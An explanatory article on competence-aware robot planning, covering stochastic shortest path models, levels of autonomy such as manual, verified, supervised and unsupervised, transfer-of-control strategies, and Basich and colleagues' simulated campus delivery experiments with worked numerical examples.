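# Planning with levels of autonomy: stochastic shortest path models of competence-aware robots

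## Planning under uncertainty and the idea of levels of autonomy

A competence-aware system is a planning model for robots that sometimes need people. For each action in its plan, the robot also chooses a level of autonomy. It can leave the action to a person, ask permission first, act while someone watches, or act alone. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) introduced the model, with a delivery robot and a self-driving car as test cases.

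*Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Zilberstein) uses the term "semi-autonomous" for any system that requires some human intervention to complete its task. Most so-called autonomous systems now under development probably qualify. *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of CoBot, an office delivery robot that has no arms, so a person has to put the parcel in its basket and take it out again.

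The model's mathematics comes from the stochastic shortest path problem, which operations researchers have studied since the 1960s. The levels of autonomy come from research on how people work with automation.

### Stochastic shortest path problems

In an ordinary shortest path problem there is a map, each road on it has a length, and the task is to find the shortest route to a destination. A stochastic shortest path problem (SSP) adds chance. The planner picks an action, and where that action leads is partly a matter of luck. An SSP consists of:

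- a finite set of states, each a complete description of the situation as far as the planner is concerned;
- a finite set of actions;
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a cost function C(s, a), the positive price of taking action a in state s;
- a start state, and one or more goal states where the robot stops and pays nothing further.

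A solution is a policy, a rule π that gives the action to take in every state. A fixed list of moves would not do, because the robot cannot know in advance which states it will pass through. The worth of a policy in a state is its expected cost-to-go, the average total cost of getting from there to a goal:

Vπ(s) = C(s, π(s)) + Σ T(s, π(s), s′) · Vπ(s′)

The sum runs over every possible next state s′. In words, the cost from here equals the price of the next action plus the average cost from wherever that action leads. The best achievable cost-to-go, V(s), satisfies the Bellman equation, which has the same form except that the planner takes the cheapest action at each step:

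V(s) = min over a of [ C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) · V(s′) ]

The quantity in square brackets is the Q-value of action a in state s, or Q(s, a). It is the expected total cost of taking that action now and acting optimally afterward. Q-values let a planner compare individual actions, and *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) uses them to define a robot's competence.

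For example, suppose a robot has to get a parcel past a stiff door. Each push costs 1 and opens the door with probability 0.2. If the robot keeps pushing until the door opens, its expected cost V satisfies V = 1 + 0.8V, so V = 5. A detour through another corridor costs 4 and always works, so the detour is better. Pushing once and then taking the detour if the door stays shut has an expected cost of 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.2, which is the Q-value of pushing and is also higher than 4. Pushing is better than the detour only if the probability of success is above 0.25.

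The calculation assumes that the door is just as stiff after ten failed pushes as before the first, because the probabilities in an SSP depend only on the current state and action. A designer who wants the robot to learn from its failures at the door has to include the number of failures in the state.

### When an optimal policy exists

Eaton and Zadeh first posed the stochastic shortest path problem as a problem of pursuit, in which a pursuer must intercept a randomly moving target in the least expected time. Later writers called it the first passage problem and transient programming. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis gave it its current name in their 1991 paper, *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*.

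Their paper also sets out when the problem has a well-behaved solution. Call a policy proper if it reaches a goal with probability 1 from every state, and improper otherwise. An optimal policy is certain to exist if two things hold:

- at least one proper policy exists;
- every improper policy has infinite expected cost from at least one state.

Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis proved that the optimal costs are then the only solution of the Bellman equation, and that some proper policy achieves them.

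The model breaks down if either requirement fails. If the door is locked and the other corridor is closed, no policy reaches the goal, so every plan has infinite cost and there is nothing left to optimize. If the corridor is reopened but the robot can wait in front of the door at no cost, the lowest-cost plan is to wait forever, at a total cost of zero, without delivering anything. The Bellman equation then no longer determines the optimal cost. With waiting and the detour as the only options, it becomes V = min(V, 4), which every number up to 4 satisfies.

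Giving waiting any positive cost solves the second problem. More generally, if there are finitely many states and actions and every action outside the goal has a positive cost, an improper policy has infinite expected cost from at least one state. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis had to state this as a requirement because they also allowed negative costs. Competence-aware systems use positive costs, so they only need a proper policy to exist, but one may not exist. For example, a rule that forbids the robot to open doors by itself can remove the only way to the goal if the person it must ask always refuses.

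Value iteration, the textbook method for solving an SSP, starts from any guess at the costs-to-go and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to every state. In the stiff-door example, starting from zero, it reaches 4 on the eighth pass. Labelled real-time dynamic programming (LRTDP), which Basich and colleagues used in their experiments, simulates runs from the start state, updates only the states it visits and marks them as solved when their values converge. In *Solving Stochastic Shortest-Path Problems with RTDP*, a modified algorithm of this family outperformed value iteration by several orders of magnitude on large problems.

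### Levels of autonomy

The SSP as described so far does not include a person. The usual way to describe a person's part in an automated task is a scale. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) cites a ten-level scale of automation as the canonical example. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew it up in 1978 while studying remotely operated undersea vehicles. At the bottom, the person does everything. Around the middle, the computer proposes an action and carries it out if the person approves, or gives the person a limited time to veto it. At the top, the computer decides and acts without regard to the person. Sheridan later worked with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens on a version that rates four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can therefore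 be rated as highly automated in one function and barely automated in another.

The best-known scale today is for cars. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines five levels of driving automation above a level 0, at which the driver does all the driving. Other fields have their own scales. Basich and colleagues describe a four-level scheme for surgical robots. At the lower two levels the robot only assists the surgeon, and at the upper two it carries out the procedure and the surgeon helps select the strategy.

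Such scales have their critics, but they give a planner a short list of distinct options. They don't provide a way to choose among them. A scale like SAE's classifies a product, so the manufacturer builds a feature to a certain level and states that level in the manual. Adjustable autonomy is the idea that the system should move between levels during a task, by tightening or relaxing the limits on what it may do alone. A closely related idea is mixed-initiative control, where either the person or the machine can decide to step in. Basich and colleagues place their work under adjustable autonomy because the planner in their model assigns work to both the person and the machine.

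### When to hand over a decision

A system that can adjust its autonomy needs a way to tell when to do so. Early approaches used one-off tests. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) lists several from the literature. Depending on the test, the system passed the decision to the user if doing so had higher expected utility, if the system was very uncertain, or if a mistake could cause serious harm. Under all of these tests, the system either asked the user and waited or acted alone.

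Scerri and his colleagues at the University of Southern California had tried this on themselves with a system called Electric Elves. It gave each member of their research group a software agent, named Friday, that could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user to give a talk. The first version learned two decision trees from the user's past answers, one to predict what the user would want and another to decide whether to ask. When Friday asked, it waited indefinitely for an answer, while colleagues sat in the meeting room without hearing from it. The group added a five-minute limit, after which Friday would decide for itself.

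That made things better on average but occasionally much worse. Scerri and colleagues recount that one Friday agent cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had over-generalized from its training examples. Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. A third postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It applied its learned rule correctly, but the rule treated each delay separately. A method that added up the cost of the whole sequence would have chosen one longer delay.

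Their remedy was to plan the handover as a sequence of steps, which they call a transfer-of-control strategy. The strategy H(5)A, for instance, gives the human five minutes to decide, then lets the agent decide if no answer comes. A third kind of step, written D, changes the arrangements with everyone else, usually by postponing something, which gains time but has drawbacks. In ADAH, the agent tries to decide, postpones the meeting if it can't, tries again, and finally hands the decision to the human.

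To compare strategies, Scerri and colleagues assign each possible decision-maker an expected decision quality EQ(t) and a probability of responding at each time t. They subtract a penalty W(t), which never decreases over time, for keeping the team waiting until t. A strategy's expected utility is the average of EQ(t) − W(t) over the possible response times, weighted by probability and adjusted for any D steps.

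As a simplified example, suppose the user's decision is worth 10, the agent's own decision is worth 4, and a five-minute wait reduces the value by 2 whether or not the user replies. Acting alone yields 4. If the user replies with probability 0.6, H(5)A yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 − 2 = 5.6, so asking is worthwhile. If the probability is only 0.3, the same strategy yields 3.8, and Friday should act alone. The break-even probability is one third. Even a user with much better judgement than the agent is not worth asking if they rarely answer, so a planner that involves people needs a forecast of their responses as well as a value for their time.

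For the working system, the group used a Markov decision process, the wider family of models to which SSPs belong, to choose the strategy. In experiments the agent made more decisions alone as the cost of transferring control rose, as one would hope. Less predictably, it also acted more autonomously when the cost of changing the arrangements was either very low or very high, and deferred to people more when the cost was in between. The group used Electric Elves for over six months, and the new version made many thousands of autonomy decisions. Scerri and colleagues judge these to have been consistently sensible, though they had built the system themselves and had been on the receiving end of two of the failures described above. Some users still wanted a say in the decisions, so the group added safety constraints that let a user forbid or require particular actions regardless of the calculated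 strategy.

The problem still arises today. Mirsky and colleagues describe a language-model assistant that may move a routine appointment but should not cancel an important meeting, and they recommend transfer-of-control strategies as one source of rules for it.

### Handing over the wheel

Friday could settle each question without planning a route. A car that drives itself only on some roads has a harder task, because the choices of route and driver depend on each other. Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein (2016) model both choices together in *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems*. Each state records where the car is and who is in control, and each action specifies where to go next and who should be in control after that.

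The handover from car to driver can fail. Suppose the car is driving itself on a motorway and must leave at an exit that leads to roads it cannot handle. It picks the action "take the exit, driver in control afterwards". The car takes the exit itself, and control passes to the driver with some probability, say 0.9. Otherwise, the car arrives on a road it can't drive, with a driver who is looking at a phone. Wray and colleagues treat that as a dead end, a state from which no goal is reachable. A planner that accounts for the probability of failure can request the handover earlier or pick a different exit. Wray and colleagues call a policy strong if it guarantees that whoever is in control is always able to drive.

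The 0.9 comes from a second, smaller model of the minutes before the handover, in which the car sends the driver increasingly insistent messages and watches for a reaction. The car cannot observe directly whether the driver is paying attention, so this model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the planner has to infer the state from noisy sensors. Solving it gives the chance of a successful handover in each situation, which the route planner, an SSP, takes as an input. Wray and colleagues tested the combination on road data from 10 cities and found that collaboration between car and driver brought benefits. Their model depends heavily on the assumption that the car can always abandon a handover safely by pulling over, which would fail in a tunnel or on a bridge without a hard shoulder.

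In this model, exactly one party is in control at any moment, so a person cannot merely approve or monitor an action. *Abstractions in Reasoning for Long-Term Autonomy* (Wray, 2019) describes a framework with varying levels of assistance, in which the system may ask a human for approval as well as for direct control. The competence-aware system, which Wray also co-authored, is built like the 2016 model, but it replaces drivers with levels of autonomy and omits the exchange of messages before a handover.

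## How the model adds a level of autonomy to every action

A competence-aware system starts from an ordinary SSP that describes only the task. Its designers add an autonomy model, which lists the levels and the situations in which the robot may use them, and a feedback model, which predicts how the person will respond. The planner solves a larger SSP that combines all three models and pairs every action with a level. Basich and colleagues published the fullest version in 2022. Their two 2020 papers have the same structure but differ in some details, a few of which affect which level has the lowest cost.

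### The task on its own

Basich and colleagues call the SSP for the task the domain model. For a delivery robot in an office building, a state might record where the robot is, which way it is facing and whether the door ahead is open. The actions might be to drive on, turn around or open the door. The transition function T describes what happens when the robot acts by itself. If the robot opens a certain kind of door on eight tries out of ten, T gives that outcome a probability of 0.8.

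The robot does not revise T as it gains experience. Basich and colleagues assume that the designers got T roughly right for every situation in which the person would let the robot act autonomously. In other situations an error in T should do little harm, but only if the person knows what the robot can't do and therefore refuses the action or takes it over.

### Levels and permissions

The autonomy model consists of a set of levels, an autonomy profile κ and a cost of autonomy μ. A level is a set of limits on how the robot may carry out an action, and each limit goes with some form of human help that makes up for it. The standard set has four levels:

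- manual control: the person performs the action, either by hand or by steering the robot remotely;
- verified: the robot asks for approval and acts only if it gets it;
- supervised: the robot acts while a person watches, ready to take over;
- unsupervised: the robot acts, and nobody has to watch.

The autonomy profile κ(s, l, a) is the set of levels the robot may use for action a in state s, given that it used level l for its previous action. The planner can't choose a level outside this set, even if that level would otherwise be the best choice. In Basich and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, an ethical constraint might forbid the car to hand control to a drowsy driver. A legal constraint might forbid it to drive itself in a school zone, and a technical one might forbid it to drive itself in snow, which interferes with its sensors. These constraints last as long as the car is in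 use. Other limits are tentative, such as a rule that a new car must ask before it edges out into a lane it can't see. To lift a tentative limit, the robot has to ask the person for permission to try the new level, which Basich and colleagues call gated exploration.

A designer can set κ anywhere between two extremes. If κ permits exactly one level for each action in each state, the planner has no levels to choose between, and the problem is no harder than the original task. If κ permits every level everywhere, the optimal plan is sure to be available, but the search takes longer and the robot may act alone where it shouldn't. Basich and colleagues recommend tight limits where a failure would have serious consequences, such as at a large intersection with pedestrians, and looser limits for situations such as highway driving.

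The model adds a cost of autonomy μ, for operating at a given level, to the ordinary cost C of the action. If a car needs approval from a remote operator, μ can include the time the car waits for an operator to become free. If a battery-powered robot uses more detailed sensing at some levels than at others, μ can include the extra energy.

### Predicting the person

The feedback model consists of the signals the robot can receive, the feedback profile λ, the human cost ρ, and the human transition function τ.

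The robot can receive four signals: approval, disapproval, an override or no feedback. At the verified level, the person approves or disapproves the robot's request by voice or by pressing a button on a touchscreen. A driver overrides a car by braking, accelerating or steering while it is driving itself. Other researchers have had people score a robot's actions with numbers or demonstrate whole tasks. Basich and colleagues preferred a few discrete signals because the robot can store them compactly and is unlikely to misread them. These signals lose some information, since an override to prevent a scratch counts the same as one to prevent a collision.

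The feedback profile λ gives the probability of each signal, given the state, the level the robot used just before, and the action and level it is now attempting. For instance, the probability that an operator lets the robot open a door might be 0.95 for a light door and 0.1 for a heavy one, if the operator thinks the robot would damage itself opening heavy doors.

The human cost ρ is the burden on the person. Often this is mainly the value of what else they could have been doing, but it can also include effort and stress. For example, watching a car turn left takes as long as steering it by hand, but steering is more work. People also tire of repeated requests, which ρ can reflect only crudely because it depends on nothing earlier than the previous level of autonomy.

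The human transition function τ(s, a, s′) gives the probability that the task moves to state s′ if the person takes over when the robot attempts action a in state s. It can differ from T. For example, a person who opens a door for a robot will nearly always succeed, and a driver who grabs the wheel may do something quite different from what the car was attempting.

At the start the robot knows neither λ nor τ, so it estimates them. It records each response with the state, action and level that led to it, and a statistical model uses these records to predict the next response. If the robot knew both functions perfectly, it would only have to plan. In some cases the designers could then also omit κ. If the operator always overrode actions that broke a rule, the designers would not need to list the forbidden levels in advance, but the operator would take on part of their work.

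### One larger problem

In the combined problem, a state is a pair (s, l), where s is the task state and l is the level that the robot used for its previous action. Basich and colleagues call this a factored state. An action is also a pair, (a, l′), where a is the task action and l′ is the level at which to attempt it. A policy therefore specifies both the next task action and its level of autonomy. With four levels, a task with 1,000 states and 5 actions grows to 4,000 states and 20 actions, so the planner has up to 16 times as many combinations of state and action to evaluate.

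Storing the last level accounts for a factor of four in that growth, but it has two uses. First, it helps predict how people will respond, which depends on what they were just doing. Basich and colleagues suggest that a person who has already been supervising the robot is less likely to override its next action, because they have seen what it is doing. Second, it lets the designer add a small cost for each change of level, which discourages the planner from alternating. A person who has to start and stop watching every few seconds can't get much else done. Both uses require the last level to be part of the state, because an SSP has no memory beyond its current state.

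The cost of an action at a level of autonomy has three components, C, μ and ρ, which the designer combines into one number, most simply as a weighted sum. The planner then looks for the policy with the lowest expected total cost among those that κ permits. A goal state of the task usually counts as a goal at any level, so the robot can take the last step alone or with help.

### Where each level leads

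The remaining piece is the transition function of the combined problem. Suppose the robot is in task state s and attempts action a. The probability that the task is in state s′ afterwards depends on the level:

- manual control: τ(s, a, s′)
- verified: λ(approval) · Psup(s′) + λ(disapproval) · [s′ = s]
- supervised: Psup(s′) = λ(none) · T(s, a, s′) + λ(override) · τ(s, a, s′)
- unsupervised: λ(none) · T(s, a, s′) + λ(override) · τ(s, a, s′)

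Each λ stands for the probability of that signal given the state, the last level, the action and the level of the attempt. The supervised and unsupervised lines look identical but can give different results because these probabilities depend on the level of the attempt. An override is normally less likely when nobody has to be watching.

Under manual control, the outcome depends only on τ, not on the robot's own abilities. At the supervised and unsupervised levels, the task can reach s′ either through the robot's own action, without human intervention, or because the person takes over and brings it there. At the verified level, the robot first needs the person's approval. If the person approves, the robot carries out the action under supervision, so the person can still step in. If the person refuses, the state stays the same. The bracket [s′ = s] equals 1 when s′ is the current state and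 0 otherwise, so the whole probability of a refusal goes to staying in s.

In all four cases, the level the robot has just used becomes the stored level. A robot that has been refused at a door is still at the closed door, and its factored state now records that it last acted at the verified level, but not that it was refused.

### Opening a door at each level

Doors are a recurring example in this research. In *Improving Competence via Iterative State Space Refinement*, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues sent a small wheeled robot that could push doors open but not pull them across a building. The shortest route led through a pull door, and on its first trip the robot had to ask a person to open it.

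In a simpler example with invented numbers, a robot stands at a closed door. It can push the door open with probability 0.8, while a person always succeeds. Every attempt has a time cost of 1, whatever the level. The cost to the person is 4 for opening the door or overriding the robot, and 1 for answering a question or watching. The operator approves 95% of requests, overrides 10% of supervised attempts and never intervenes when the robot is unsupervised. To keep the example short, μ is zero and the last level has no effect.

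| Level | Chance that the door is open after one attempt | Expected cost of the attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manual control | 1 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| Verified | 0.95 × 0.82 = 0.779 | 1 + 1 + 0.95 × 1.4 = 3.33 |
| Supervised | 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.82 | 1 + 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.4 |
| Unsupervised | 0.8 | 1 |

Under manual control, the operator opens the door. At the supervised level, the robot pushes the door while the operator watches. With probability 0.9 the operator does not intervene, and the push then works with probability 0.8. Otherwise, the operator steps in and opens the door. At the verified level, the robot first asks for permission and goes ahead in the same way only if the operator says yes. This explains the factor of 0.95 and the extra cost of asking. The 1.4 in that row is the cost of supervision, made up of 1 for watching and 0.4 for the occasional override. At the unsupervised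 level, the robot pushes the door on its own.

The 0.82 for the supervised level is probably too low. It comes from multiplying the chance of no override by the robot's average success rate, as if the operator stepped in at random. An attentive operator will step in mostly when the push is about to fail. If every override happens on a push that would have failed, the door is open afterwards with probability 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. The transition rule can't represent this, because λ depends on the state in which the robot starts the action and not on how the action is going. A designer could split the push into several shorter actions, with intermediate states that record whether the door is moving, but this would make the planning problem larger.

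### What changed between 2020 and 2022

In the 2020 version, once a person approves an action, the robot carries it out and the person cannot step in. Nobody can override the robot at the unsupervised level either. Basich and colleagues used only T in these two cases, whereas the later rule also includes overrides.

The small change at the verified level can reverse the robot's choice. Suppose κ rules out unsupervised operation at the door. The 2020 rule suggests that an operator who has said yes is then free to go back to work. In that case, a request costs 2 and opens the door with probability 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, so asking until the door opens has an expected cost of 2 / 0.76, or about 2.6. Repeated supervised attempts have an expected cost of 2.4 / 0.82, or about 2.9, so the robot should ask. Under the 2022 rule, the operator answers the question and then also watches. The expected cost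 of asking, followed by the best available plan if the door stays shut, rises to about 4.0, so the robot should go straight to the supervised level.

This result does not depend on the example's numbers. In the 2022 version, if the person says yes, the robot makes a supervised attempt that it could have made without asking. If the person says no, the robot stays in the same state. As long as asking has a cost and the last level used does not affect responses or costs, an optimal plan never asks about an action that κ already allows under supervision. The verified level is then useful only where κ requires it, or while the robot is still learning how the person responds.

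Allowing overrides at the unsupervised level makes the model more realistic for cars, where a driver who doesn't have to pay attention can still grab the wheel. Basich and colleagues expect such overrides to be rare. In one of their two driving simulations, they set the probability to zero, which is equivalent to the 2020 rule for that level.

The other three changes are more technical. In 2020, κ depended only on the state and the action. In the 2022 version it also depends on the last level, so a designer can, for example, forbid a jump from manual control straight to unsupervised operation. The 2020 papers allowed any function that combined the three costs into one number. The 2022 paper keeps them as a vector, which allows other ways of weighing human effort, such as capping it, although Basich and colleagues caution that their proofs assume a single combined cost. The goal changed from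 one factored state to a set of them. Read literally, the earlier definition required the robot to finish its task at one particular level.

The 2022 version no longer requires every pair of levels to be ranked. The levels have a partial order, in which one level ranks above another only if it is at least as good for every possible task. For example, phoning a remote operator might work better in some buildings and asking a passer-by in others, in which case neither level is higher. The printed definition ranks the level with the lower V as the lower level. That would be right if V were a reward, but V is a cost here, so the inequality seems to be reversed. The ranking matters mainly for gated exploration, because a robot may request only a level next to one it already has.

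*An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy*, a 2023 dissertation, extends the model to robots that can't fully observe their own state and to teams of operators who differ from one another. The 2022 paper had left partial observability open because a robot that is unsure of its state doesn't know which state a person's response refers to.

### Competence

The planner chooses among the levels by cost, and Basich and colleagues define competence in the same terms. The competence of the system for action a in state s is the level with the lowest expected total cost, given the person's true pattern of responses:

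χ(s, a) = the level l that minimizes Q(s, (a, l); λᴴ)

Here λᴴ is the true pattern, which the robot's estimate λ approximates, and Q is the usual Q-value for an action at a given level. Competence is therefore a level rather than a score, and a system is level-optimal in a state if it acts at its level of competence there. The experiments measure the share of states where it does so.

For the door and the operator in the example, Q is 5 for manual control, 3.61 for verified operation, 2.63 for supervised and 1.25 for unsupervised. The robot's competence is therefore unsupervised operation.

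In another case, the same robot faces the same door, but the operator wrongly believes that the robot will break the hinges. This operator refuses every request and overrides every attempt. An override has a cost of 4 when the operator is already watching and 6 when they have to come over from other work.

| Level | Expected cost with the first operator | Expected cost with the distrustful operator |
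| --- | --- | --- |
| Manual control | 5 | 5 |
| Verified | 3.61 | 7 |
| Supervised | 2.63 | 6 |
| Unsupervised | 1.25 | 7 |

Manual control now has the lowest cost. At the verified level, the robot incurs a cost of 2 for a request that achieves nothing, then a cost of 5 for the operator to open the door. Supervised and unsupervised attempts also end with the operator opening the door. The robot can still push the door open eight times out of ten, but its competence has dropped from the highest level to the lowest.

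Basich and colleagues accept this consequence. They describe competence as a property of the robot and the person together, and write that the system "is only as competent as the human authority believes it to be". This also explains why the highest level a person allows isn't always the best one. If the person trusts the robot less when it is unsupervised and keeps interrupting it, a lower level may have a lower total cost.

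The point depends on the 2022 transition rule. In the 2020 version, nobody can interrupt an unsupervised robot, so the distrustful operator's opinion would not affect the cost of that level, which would stay at 1.25. The robot's competence would formally be unsupervised operation, but κ would keep the robot from using that level because the operator would never give permission to add it.

In computer science, competence usually means a measure of performance, such as a classifier's accuracy. Basich and colleagues instead based their definition on human workers. A competent employee knows which jobs to do alone, when to ask for help and what kind of help to ask for. The researchers also wanted to avoid an arbitrary threshold. If a robot counted as competent at opening doors once it succeeded 90% of the time, they would have to justify choosing 90% rather than 80% or 99%, and the right figure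 would surely be different for a glass door.

Minimizing cost handles the glass door, but the threshold remains. With the first operator, pushing until the door opens has an expected cost of 1/p, where p is the chance that a push works, and manual control costs 5, so acting alone is cheaper whenever p is above 0.2. If each failed push also did damage worth 20, the break-even point would rise to 0.84, and the robot in the example, whose pushes work with probability 0.8, should leave the door to the operator. The threshold now follows from the costs, which is an improvement because people can argue about what a broken door costs more easily than about what "competent" means. But someone still has to set those costs, including that of the operator's time.

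Competence also depends on what the robot can perceive. If its state description doesn't distinguish push doors from pull doors, an operator who sensibly approves only push doors will seem to answer at random. The robot then has a single λ for both kinds of door, and the best level given that λ may be low even though the robot could handle half the doors without help. It is more dangerous for the operator to trust the robot too much, because they won't stop it, and if T is also too optimistic, the calculation won't reveal the mistake. Basich and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the operator understands the robot well enough to prevent actions it can't perform.

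### When no plan reaches the goal

By assumption, the domain model has a proper policy, one that is certain to reach a goal. Adding levels of autonomy can leave the model without one, as Basich and colleagues prove with a small example. The system has only one level, at which the robot must ask before every action, and in the starting state the person refuses every request. The robot can never leave that state, which is not a goal, so no policy reaches a goal.

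This failure occurs only if the operator at the door never approves a request. If the operator approved one request in a hundred, the problem would be valid again, and the robot's best plan might be to keep asking until the operator agreed, which would take about a hundred requests on average. The model treats each request as an independent draw from λ, so it cannot represent an operator whose first refusal is final.

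Refusals can also create dead ends that the robot might reach only later. Other researchers have developed methods for SSPs with dead ends. The new costs, μ and ρ, don't cause a similar problem because they are never negative, so they can't cancel an action's positive cost and let the robot wait forever at zero cost.

Basich and colleagues ensure that a proper policy exists by including a level of autonomy, such as manual control, at which the person is certain to complete any action or task, possibly at a high cost. The robot can then always fall back on the person. The planner will use this option sparingly if the cost is high, but the problem is solvable because the cost is finite.

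The repair works only if κ permits manual control wherever the robot might need it and a capable person is there. But one of the constraints that Basich and colleagues list for cars forbids the car to hand control to a drowsy driver, and another forbids it to drive itself in snow. If the driver is drowsy in a snowstorm, κ could permit no level for the next stretch of road. The designers would then have to give the car another action that is safe without anyone's help, such as pulling over. The 2016 model by Wray and colleagues assumed that pulling over was always possible.

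## A delivery robot on a campus: which levels it ends up using

Basich and colleagues first tried the model on a robot that carries packages between rooms on a simulated university campus. The person who helped the robot was also simulated. The experiment tracked which of the four levels the robot settled on as it learned how that person responded.

### The map and its obstacles

The robot has to get from one room to another, which can mean leaving a building, crossing a road and entering a different building. It faces two kinds of obstacle.

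The robot can tell whether a crosswalk has no traffic, light traffic or heavy traffic. Some crosswalks also have a worse view of the road than others, but the robot's model leaves this out. The robot may therefore get approval at one crosswalk and a refusal at another that looks the same to it. Because the view from a given crosswalk doesn't change, the robot can in principle still learn which crosswalks lead to refusals. In some cases it learns to go around a nearby parking lot instead.

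The doors are blue, green or red. The robot sees the colors, but their meaning changes from building to building. For example, the robot might be allowed to open green doors in the library but not in the chemistry building. Lessons from one building can therefore mislead the robot in the next, and it has to work out what the colors mean in each building from the person's responses.

The robot may act unsupervised from the start when it is away from obstacles. At every door and crosswalk, the autonomy profile κ initially allows only manual control and verified operation. The robot can add higher levels there only through gated exploration, one level at a time.

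### The same delivery 150 times

In the first of two campus experiments, the robot repeatedly made a delivery from a fixed start to a fixed goal, and each delivery was one episode. Basich and colleagues ran the experiment 10 times and averaged the results. They mainly measured the share of states in which the robot was level-optimal, meaning that it acted at its level of competence.

By episode 150, the robot was level-optimal in almost 100% of reachable states (those its current plan could lead to). This took about 275 feedback signals, or fewer than two per delivery, most of them in the early episodes. The results varied little from trial to trial.

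The share stopped at about 90% over the whole map, and it was about the same over the states that the robot had entered at least once. Once the robot has found a good route, it stops visiting most other places and gets no more feedback about them. It tried some of these places early on and abandoned them before it had learned the right level.

The planner's estimate of the cost of a delivery jumped in the first few episodes, then fell steadily and levelled off. Refusals probably caused the jump. With no data, the robot has to start from a default guess about how the person will respond, and early refusals would raise its estimate of the cost of passing some obstacles.

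The share of actions at each level changed as follows:

| Level | Episode 0 | Episode 25 | Episode 100 | Episode 150 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manual control | 12.5% | 25.0% | 18.2% | 12.5% |
| Verified | 45.8% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Supervised | 0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unsupervised | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |

On the first delivery, the robot asked for approval for almost half of its actions. By episode 25 it was doing half of its actions under supervision, and by episode 100 it no longer used either of these two middle levels. Manual control made up the same share of actions at the end as at the start, so the share that had first needed approval had in effect all moved to unsupervised operation.

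These percentages probably come from single short trips. The figures for episode 0 match 3, 11 and 10 actions out of 24, and the other episodes' figures also match small whole numbers. Averages over 10 trials would be unlikely to do that. If the percentages do come from single trips, one action more or less could shift a share by four percentage points or more.

In episode 25, only 12.5% of the robot's actions were unsupervised, although it could act alone wherever there was no obstacle. Basich and colleagues do not explain this low share. The robot may have made many more attempts at obstacles on that trip. It may also have been trying supervised operation in open areas, since its exploration rule lets it test the level below its current one as well as the level above.

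### Why the middle levels disappeared

In the 2020 model, the person can send feedback only at the verified and supervised levels, so a robot that doesn't yet know how the person will respond has to use these middle levels to find out.

At first, the robot must ask before opening any door, even one that the person would let it open alone. After enough approvals for such a door, the planner predicts that the answer will be yes, so asking seems to waste the person's time, and the robot requests permission to try the supervised level. It then opens the door while the person watches. Once it finds that the person rarely overrides it, it requests permission to open the door alone.

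When the person thinks the robot can't handle a door, they refuse its requests. Each refusal takes up the person's time and leaves the robot in front of a closed door, so the planner learns to choose manual control straight away. The two operators in the earlier door example led to the same two extremes.

On this route, the middle levels were useful for the information they produced, and the robot stopped using them once it had that information. If it had known the person's responses from the start, it would have had no reason to ask or be watched.

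Basich and colleagues do not expect this pattern in every domain. They attribute it to the robot's competence on this task and to the cost of human help at the middle levels. With a lower cost for supervision or a higher cost for failures, the robot might have settled on supervised operation at some obstacles. They do not list the costs they used on the campus, so readers cannot work out how close the middle levels came to being the best choice.

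A follow-up published later in 2020 showed that the robot must also be able to predict the person's responses. Basich and colleagues used a campus where doors also differed in size and in whether the robot had to push or pull them. The simulated person took both into account, but the standard robot could represent only whether a door was open or closed, so the person's responses appeared inconsistent.

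With a fixed delivery, that robot did not reach 40% level-optimality even over the states it had visited, and it kept receiving feedback at the same rate. Since approvals, refusals and overrides come only from the middle levels, the robot must have kept using those levels. A modified robot that could add missing features to its description of the state did much better and needed less feedback.

A robot that drops the middle levels completely and uses only manual control and unsupervised operation no longer receives approvals, refusals or overrides. If its motor wears out, or if the person becomes more willing to trust it at a certain door, it has no new feedback to learn this from. Basich and colleagues list faster relearning after a change in the robot's abilities as future work. In the 2022 version of the model, the person can also override an unsupervised robot, so the robot can still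 get that kind of feedback.

### A different delivery each time

In the second experiment, Basich and colleagues picked the start and goal at random from a set of rooms before each episode. By episode 150, the robot was level-optimal in about 95% of all states, compared with about 90% when it repeated a single delivery, after a similar number of feedback signals. By episode 450, it was level-optimal in close to 100% of states. It had used about 375 signals in total by then, so the last 300 deliveries required little help.

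Varied deliveries cover more of the map because the robot has to take different routes. A door that is off the route for one delivery may be on the only sensible route for another, so the robot eventually has to deal with it and gets feedback. The proof that a competence-aware system eventually becomes level-optimal everywhere assumes that the robot keeps encountering every combination of state and action, which happens with random deliveries but not with a single repeated one.

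In the follow-up, the robot only ever used one crosswalk on its fixed delivery. Even the modified robot, which could add features to its model, never learned that visibility mattered, because it had no second crosswalk to compare with the first. With random deliveries, the modified robot reached nearly 100% level-optimality across the map.

A robot that makes varied deliveries returns to any given door less often, so it takes longer to learn what the person thinks of that door. Generalizing from one place to another helps, although the door colors in the first campus simulation limit how far the robot can safely do so. However, Basich and colleagues expect a robot trained on random deliveries to perform close to optimally on a new delivery from the start. If a closed corridor forced a robot trained on one delivery to take a detour, it could encounter doors it had barely begun to learn about.

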